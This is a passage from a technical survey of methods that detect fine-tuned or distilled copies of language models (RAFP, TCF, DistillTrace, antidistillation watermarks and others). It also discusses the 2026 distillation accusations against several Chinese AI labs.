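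Adding a fine-tuned relative whose weights were almost identical to the original's helped much less than adding the pruned one, probably because a near-duplicate hardly constrains the search. The more durable prompts also matched unrelated models more often, 3.5% of the time on average and 8% for one Qwen model. CodeLlama's 12% is therefore barely distinguishable from an unrelated model's score, and a mathematics model derived from CodeLlama scored only 4%.

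### RAFP: starting from rare prompts

In TRAP and ProFLingo, the owner chooses the answer and forces the model to give it. *RAFP* (Tsai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from an answer that the model already gives to a very unlikely prompt.

1. They pick the first few tokens at random, then let the protected model continue the prompt from its least likely next tokens instead of its most likely ones. The result is a nonsensical string, 32 tokens long in their implementation.
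2. They record the model's answer, taking the most probable token at every step. This removes the randomness, so the same prompt and template always give the same answer.
3. They adjust the prompt with GCG to make that answer more probable. The full version of the method does this on the protected model and two fine-tuned versions of it, under several system prompts, and accepts a prompt only after success in repeated independent searches.

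Before releasing the model, the owner publishes a hash of each secret prompt and its answer. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it some of these prompts and counts how many of its answers match the recorded ones. If enough match, the owner reveals a matching prompt and answer, which anyone can check against the published hash. The owner also shows that unrelated models don't give the same answer.

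Registration doesn't fully prevent false claims. Tsai and colleagues point out that an attacker could post an odd prompt and answer online, register the hash, wait for a developer to train on the page, and then claim the developer's model as their own. Longer answers make this harder because they must appear more often in the training data for the model to learn them.

### Why a fine-tuned copy should keep the answers

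Tsai and colleagues argue that fine-tuning data contain almost nothing like these prompts, so training has little reason to change the answers. One step of fine-tuning moves the weights by the learning rate $\eta$ times the average gradient $g_i$ of the $n$ training examples. If $g_F$ is the gradient for the fingerprint's answer, the log-probability of that answer changes by about

$$\Delta \approx \eta \left| \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \langle g_F, g_i \rangle \right|$$

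The inner product is large when a training example pulls the weights in a direction that matters to the fingerprint. Examples with rare prompts may do so, but they make up only a small share $\rho$ of the data. Ordinary examples should pull in unrelated directions, some raising the probability and some lowering it, and largely cancel out. If no gradient is longer than $L$, this gives the bound

$$\Delta \leq \eta L^2 \left( \rho + (1-\rho)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} \right) + O(\eta^2)$$

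with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $\rho = 0.001$, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bracket is about 0.028, so the change is at most about 3% of what it could be if every example pulled directly on the fingerprint.

The bound is a weak guarantee because it covers only one step, while fine-tuning takes many, and its proof assumes that the ordinary examples cancel out on average. If they all pull slightly in the same direction, more data won't reduce the effect, which builds up with every step. ProFLingo's prefixes are also strings that nobody would type, yet fine-tuning on 800 examples disabled a third of them.

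### RAFP's results

Tsai and colleagues made ten prompts for each of four models: Llama 2 in two sizes, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned each model on five datasets: two of conversations, two of general instructions and one of programming tasks. They then measured the share of prompts that still produced the recorded answer, which they call the true positive rate. This rate was 92% for the larger Llama 2 and 100% for the other three models. When they fine-tuned with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, the rate was 100% for all four. It also stayed at 100% when they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three datasets in succession.

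Plain GCG prompts worked only 23% of the time on the fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B, but they worked only 25% of the time on the original. Most of RAFP's advantage over them therefore came from finding working prompts more reliably, not from finding prompts that survived fine-tuning better.

Models that other people had fine-tuned were a harder test. On each of nine public descendants of Llama 2 7B, between 20% and 100% of RAFP's prompts worked, with an average of 60%. ProFLingo's prompts averaged 44% on the same models but did better than RAFP's on one, the medical model Meditron. None of RAFP's prompts worked on any of five unrelated models.

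When Tsai and colleagues optimised the prompts on the original model only, all of them failed on five of the nine public descendants. Rarity alone was therefore not enough to preserve the answers, and much of RAFP's durability seems to come from including fine-tuned versions in the search, as Wang and colleagues also do.

Rare prompts are also easy to recognise. A filter that let through 95% of ordinary prompts rejected all of RAFP's. Adding a penalty for unlikely text reduced the rejections to 20%, but the share of prompts that worked on fine-tuned copies fell from 100% to 80%. Wang and colleagues instead hide their tokens in the cells of a table, where odd fragments look less surprising. *SetPrint* (2026) uses ordinary programming questions instead of optimised prompts. It sends them to both models, with and without small typing errors, and compares how the answers change, using 200 answers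 from each model.

### The schemes compared

The table compares four of the schemes. Unless marked otherwise, percentages are the share of prompts that still gave the chosen answer. TRAP's figures for fine-tuning, merging and system prompts come from Wang's version of the scheme. Merging combines the weights of two models into one.

| | TRAP | ProFLingo | RAFP | SRAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed to make the prompts | Protected model's weights | Protected model's weights | Weights of the model and two fine-tuned versions | Weights of the model and a pruned relative |
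| Access needed to test | Text answers | Text answers | Text answers | Text answers |
| Prompts used in the tests | 100, ten answers each | 50, up to three attempts each | 10 | 50 |
| Fine-tuning | 0–30% | 14–58% | 92–100% on the developers' own copies, 20–100% on public ones | 4–60% |
| Quantisation | 79% of copies flagged, but also 59% of unrelated models | Not tested | High at 8 bits, much lower at 4 bits | No result reported |
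| Merging | 18–58% | Not tested by its developers | Not tested | 52–94% |
| Changed system prompt or template, original model | 18–48% | 92–98% | 80–100% | 72–96% |

The columns can't be used to rank the schemes, because the tests used different copies and prompts. In Wang's experiments, which kept both the same, optimising over several models and templates helped against every kind of change in the table that the experiments covered.

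A match rate well below 100% can still identify a copy if unrelated models score near zero, but the tester needs enough prompts to measure it. With ten prompts, Meditron's 20% is only two matches. More prompts also provide spares for later disputes, which is why Nasery, Hayase and colleagues train up to 24,576 prompts and answers into the model in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), a method that counts as watermarking. The owner of crafted prompts can make more at any time, but ProFLingo takes about an hour and a half per prompt, so a new set of 50 takes about 75 hours on one graphics processor.

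### Why distillation is different

A fine-tuned copy begins with the protected model's weights, so it gives the same odd answers unless fine-tuning changes them. A distilled student usually begins with other weights and has to learn the odd answers from its training data, which consist of the teacher's answers to ordinary requests. The thief has no reason to send the teacher nonsense strings, so the training data contain neither the odd prompts nor the answers to them.

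The argument for RAFP's durability is that ordinary training data barely affect a model's answers to rare prompts. This also suggests that training a student on such data won't pass on the fingerprints. Suppose the protected model gives a nine-token answer with probability 0.90, a log-probability of about −0.1. If ordinary training examples shift the log-probability by at most 0.5, a fine-tuned copy still gives the answer at least 55% of the time. A student that starts out giving each of the nine tokens a probability of 1% has a log-probability of about −41, so a shift of 0.5 makes no practical difference. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that distillation can weaken or erase their fingerprints.

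ProFLingo's prompts each put a prefix before an ordinary question, but the question probably doesn't help the fingerprint pass to a distilled model. If the thief asks the teacher where the sun rises, without the prefix, the teacher answers "east", and the student learns that instead of the fingerprint's wrong answer.

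## Detecting distilled language models

A thief trains the student on the teacher's answers to ordinary requests, so the student can be traced to its teacher only through what it learns from those answers. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* includes one of the few experiments on whether those answers transfer a fingerprint made of crafted prompts to the student.

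The scheme, TCF, uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions with answers A to D. For each question, the owner notes the protected model's normal answer and picks as the target the letter that the model considers least likely. A GCG search, which TRAP uses to force a chosen number, then finds a prefix that makes the model give the target letter. If $q$ is the probability of the target, its log-odds are $L = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, and the owner keeps a prompt only if

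$$\Gamma = \min\{L_{\text{with prefix}},\ -L_{\text{without prefix}}\}$$

reaches a set minimum. A margin $\Gamma$ of 2 means that the model gives the target at most 12% of the time without the prefix and at least 88% of the time with it. The search stops as soon as it reaches the minimum, because stronger prefixes start to push independent models towards the target too.

The fingerprint has 20 such prompts, and the suspect's score is the share on which it gives the target letter. The tester needs only the suspect's text output. The AUC averaged 0.986 for altered copies of four protected models, but the underlying scores were less impressive. Mistral-7B-v0.3 gave the target letter on only 60% of its own fingerprint prompts, while its derivatives averaged 43% and independent models averaged 16%.

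### One student of one teacher

For the distillation test, TCF's developers asked the same Mistral model ordinary multiple-choice questions, without prefixes, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 2,472 of its single-letter answers. Llama's agreement with Mistral on new questions rose from 49% to 68%. The table gives the AUC for Llama-2-7B before and after this training. The ZeroPrint method compares how models' answers shift when the wording of a prompt changes slightly.

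| Method | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| TCF | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| TRAP | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ProFLingo | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| ZeroPrint | 0.56 | 0.25 |

Only TCF's figure rose. But every number in the table is a multiple of 1/16, rounded to two decimals, which is consistent with comparing one model with eight independent ones and counting a tie as half. Mistral's test pool contained eight independent models. If the developers calculated the figures this way, 0.88 means that the student outscored seven of the eight, or outscored six and tied with two. The rank-based p-value would then be 2/9 (0.22) at best, which is too weak to support an accusation.

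The rise from 0.31 is better evidence than the final value, since it compares the same model before and after training. The cause of the rise is less clear. The developers report no control in which Llama-2-7B learned from the true answers or from another teacher's. Training on any multiple-choice answers teaches a model to reply with one letter, and TCF counts an unreadable reply as a miss, so a model that learned only the format might also score higher. The fingerprint questions also closely resembled the training questions. If a thief instead collects computer code or long chains of reasoning, the student gets much less practice at answering exam questions the way this teacher does.

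Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, train some "shadow" models on a teacher's reasoning and add the missing control by training others only on reference answers. They measure how well each model predicts the teacher's reasoning and check which group the suspect resembles. With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the suspects, the test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02. This result also covers only one teacher, and the test needs the probabilities the suspect assigns to a given text, which many services withhold.

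### Letting the teacher grade the student's answers

A student should write text to which its teacher assigns unusually high probability. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* uses this idea in DistillTrace, a test for models that take both images and text. The tester sends the suspect 200 questions about images and runs its answers through the suspected teacher, which gives a probability $p$ for each token. An answer's score is the average of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ over its tokens. The tester also collects answers to the same questions from four reference models, scores them with the same teacher, and subtracts their average score on each question from the suspect's. Without this step, easy questions would make every suspect look like a student. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the signs and relative sizes of the 200 differences, then gives a p-value.

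The suspect model only has to return text, and the owner can get the probabilities from their own model. The 200 queries cost about 57 cents at commercial prices.

The developers distilled 64 students using four teachers, four datasets and four student models. DistillTrace had an AUC of 0.85 and detected 21 of the 64 (33%) at a false positive rate of 1%. Seven older fingerprints had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51, although four of them use the model's internals. Distillation evidently passed on to the students almost none of what those methods measure.

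Changes in how the suspect model ran made detection much harder. The detection rate fell to 19% with access to retrieved documents, 12% with a system prompt, and 10% with different sampling settings. The queries also have to resemble the task the student learned from the teacher, which an outsider may have to guess.

The p-value tests the null hypothesis that the suspect's answers are no more predictable to the teacher than the reference models' answers are. This hypothesis can be false even for an independent model, if it writes in a plainer style or its training data is similar to the teacher's, so the tester still has to set the threshold using models of known origin.

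### Expert-routing signatures

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain dozens or hundreds of small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Leave It to the Experts*, suggest that a student inherits its teacher's routing patterns. They record how often the router picks each expert for each subject, and which experts it tends to pick together. They then compare two models under the renumbering of experts that makes these patterns most similar, since the original numbering is arbitrary.

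An owner can't see the routing inside a closed model. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tune a proxy, the mixture-of-experts model Moonlight-16B-A3B, on a model's answers to 280 prompts and examine the proxy's routing instead. They do this for the teacher, and for the suspect if the suspect's weights are unavailable. The test then needs only text, but it requires fine-tuning a 16-billion-parameter model for each suspect.

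Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. On each of nine datasets, covering code, mathematics, science and riddles, they trained one student with DeepSeek's answers and one without them, then tested whether their method could identify the distilled one. They report 94% accuracy when they read the students' routing directly and 100% when they used proxies for both models. The 94% is an average over the four subject areas, and corresponds to correct answers on eight of the nine pairs. A simpler method that classifies writing style was right on seven. Asking the students which model they were never identified the distilled one.

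The chance of guessing all nine pairs correctly is 1 in 512, so the proxies do pick up a real difference. But the student's own router plays no part in that version. The proxy receives only the student's text, so any difference in the proxy's routing must come from the text. The result therefore supports the method as a test of writing habits more than it supports the claim that students inherit routing. The experiment also included no students of other teachers, and a model that had learned to reason from a different source might look just as close to DeepSeek-R1. Because the test always picks one model from each pair, it can't measure a false positive rate.

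### Comparing the suspect with its own past

Rawat and colleagues deal with natural similarity by comparing the suspect with an earlier version of itself. If $\ell_S$ is the suspect's average loss on a candidate teacher's answer, and $\ell_R$ is the earlier version's loss on the same answer, the candidate's score is

$$\ell_R - \ell_S$$

The score is high when the teacher's text is more predictable to the new version of the model than it was to the old one. Suppose candidate A's answers have a loss of 0.8 under the old version and 0.7 under the new one, while the loss on candidate B's answers falls from 1.5 to 1.0. A's text still has the lower loss under the new version, but B scores higher because its loss fell by 0.5, compared with 0.1 for A.

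Rawat and colleagues distilled 24 students from three teachers and kept the 19 that had improved on their base models. The candidate teachers for each student were these three and a fourth model that had taught none of the students. The suspect's loss alone identified the right teacher for fewer than a third of one teacher's students and for none of the other two teachers' students. When the test also used an earlier version of the suspect as a reference, it was right for all 19. The test requires probabilities from both versions, and the earlier version must not have already learned from the same teacher.

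### Marking the teacher's answers

The methods so far are passive, meaning they leave the teacher unchanged. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* describes a watermark, despite its name. The watermark changes the teacher's outputs so that students pick up a bias that the owner can measure later.

It builds on an existing watermark that uses a secret key. At each step, the key and the last two tokens determine a random half of the vocabulary, the "green" tokens. The ordinary watermark raises the logit of every green token by the same amount, and a student that trains on the text learns a weak preference for green tokens. Much of that change is wasted on tokens that teach the student little. Antidistillation fingerprinting therefore consults a proxy student, a smaller model that stands in for the thief's unknown one. If the proxy gives token $t$ a probability $q_t$, and the green tokens have a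 total probability $G$, the change to the teacher's logit is proportional to

$$\Delta_t = \begin{cases} q_t(1 - G) & \text{if } t \text{ is green} \\ -q_t G & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This approximates how much training on $t$ would raise the proxy's probability of producing green tokens. Suppose the proxy gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5 (green), 0.3 (not green) and 0.2 (green), so that $G = 0.7$. Their scores are 0.15, −0.21 and 0.06. If the proxy gives one token a probability of 0.99, every score is within about 0.01 of zero, and the scores affect the teacher's choice much less.

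To test a suspect, the owner gives it $n$ unfinished passages and counts how often its next token is green. This requires a service that will continue a partly written answer, which not all of them do. With half the vocabulary green and an observed share $g$ above one half, the p-value is at most

$$p = \exp\left(-2n\,(g - 0.5)^2\right)$$

If the suspect picks green tokens 52% of the time, 1,000 passages give a p-value of 0.45, while 10,000 give 0.0003.

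This p-value avoids the main weakness of the passive tests. The owner draws the key at random, so a model that never learned from the marked text would favor green tokens only by chance, however similar it is to the teacher. The owner can establish this without a collection of comparable independent models.

Marking makes the teacher's answers worse. At one setting, the teacher solved 67% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The test caught 55% of students that the tester could only query and whose architecture differed from the proxy's, and it flagged none of 100 students trained on unmarked answers. The ordinary watermark caught 24% with about the same loss of answer quality. With a weaker mark, the teacher solved about 80% of the problems, and with a stronger one it solved 52%. No provider would want to give paying customers answers this much worse, and the developers expect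 providers to mark only the traffic they suspect.

Other watermarks avoid this trade-off by using the key only to make random choices that the model would make anyway, which leaves the probability of each token unchanged on average. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) look for such a mark in the text of a suspected student. They calculate how training on the suspect's answers would change the weights of a small fixed model. After removing the directions of change that unmarked models share, they compare what remains with the changes produced by text marked with the true key and with decoy keys. The p-value comes from the true key's rank among the decoys, so reaching 0.001 requires at least 999 decoys.

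At a false positive rate of 0.1%, their test caught 79% of students when the mark depended on a window of one token, and 45% with a window of three. The best earlier test, which counts favoured tokens, caught 29% and 1.3% respectively. Further training on unmarked data weakens the signal in the student's text, but the signal remains easy to detect in the weights.

Neither watermark can help an owner whose model has already been distilled, because the student's weights can't depend on a key that the owner chose afterwards. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released from August 2026 onwards. Most of the models in the public accusations were released earlier.

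### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. It said the exchanges came from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic's evidence concerns who sent the requests, and includes internet addresses, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also says that other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. In its post, "behavioral fingerprinting" refers to software that recognises suspicious patterns of requests, not to fingerprinting models. Anthropic doesn't report testing any of the three companies' models.

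If the records are as Anthropic describes them, they are strong evidence that the three labs collected Claude's answers in bulk, but weaker evidence about what the labs did with the answers. The MiniMax case comes closest to connecting the collection to training, because Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax also redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. But the post summarises the records without publishing them, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

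The US government took up the issue in an April memo, covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July it accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, Kimi K3, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that outside researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some credited K3's technical innovations.

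The joint advisory in September was much more specific. In it, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models. The advisory describes how the companies got access, including through resellers known as "transfer stations" and premium subscriptions that teams of developers shared. The agencies also name specific teacher and student models, alleging, for example, that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and GPT-4o to train Kimi K2.

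These claims are about what a model was trained on, which traffic alone can't establish. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the teacher models and the skills allegedly copied, but they present neither traffic records nor tests of the suspect models. They may have intelligence that they can't publish. They also say DeepSeek collected its data between late 2024 and mid-2025, which is hard to reconcile with their listing Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a source, because Anthropic released that model in late September 2025.

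The Chinese government has defended the companies. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) quote a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson who called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Beijing had already accused American companies of training on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge that these companies used false accounts to get around a ban. At the end of September, OpenAI too accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

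### What a fingerprint could add

Testing the suspect model could provide the missing evidence that it was trained on the collected answers. The result would also be more convincing than one from a blind search, because the traffic evidence has already narrowed the list of suspects.

The traffic records would also help the owner choose queries, because they show which tasks the suspect accounts worked on. Anthropic lists coding, tool use and reasoning among the targets, so a fingerprint made of exam questions would be a poor choice. The records may also contain part of the student's training data. In the experiments on antidistillation fingerprinting, the signal was much stronger when the tester used the exact text the student had trained on. Without a watermark, the owner could check whether the suspect assigns higher probability to the recorded answers than to new answers from the same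 teacher to the same prompts.

Such a check needs probabilities from the suspect model. Several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, so a tester can compute the probabilities without the company's cooperation. Rawat and colleagues applied their method to one published model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and the best match among the candidate teachers was DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model.

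**Mixed training data** weakens all of these tests. At an average of 2,000 tokens each, the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would total 300 million tokens, a tiny share of the trillions on which a large model trains. They could still be a substantial part of the much smaller set used for fine-tuning, where distillation matters most. Under the p-value formula for watermarks, if mixing in other data cuts the student's preference for green tokens to a tenth, the owner needs a hundred times as many passages to reach the same p-value. For a passive test, more queries may not help, since the remaining signal can be smaller than the ordinary differences between independent models.

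Distillation can also be harder to detect when a model has several teachers. The agencies list 18 models from four American companies as Moonshot's sources. Rawat and colleagues test for distillation using the gap between the two highest-scoring candidate teachers. With one teacher, the top scores might be 0.30 and 0.05, a gap of 0.25. With two teachers, they might be 0.18 and 0.16, and the gap could be too small for the test to detect distillation. Rawat and colleagues assume at most one teacher and leave multiple teachers to future work. Watermarks work better in this case because each company can test for its own key. Text from other companies weakens the watermark signal but doesn't produce a false one.

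Public model outputs are harder to deal with because they can cause a real match even when the developer did nothing wrong. People post answers from Claude and GPT models on the web, and researchers publish whole datasets of them. A developer who trains on a large web crawl will pick up some of this text without opening an account with the provider. The same text gets into the training data of the independent models that a tester uses to set a threshold. If those models have learned from the teacher, the threshold rises and the test misses more students. If the tester uses models from before such text was common, an honest new model may look suspicious by comparison.

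An ordinary watermark has this problem too, since marked answers also end up on the web. A provider could reduce it by using a separate key for traffic it already suspects. The advisory recommends subtly altering answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training, and the same filter could decide which answers get the separate key. Ordinary customers' posts would not carry that key's mark, so a student model that showed it would have learned from answers given to the suspected accounts, either directly or through a reseller or another model.
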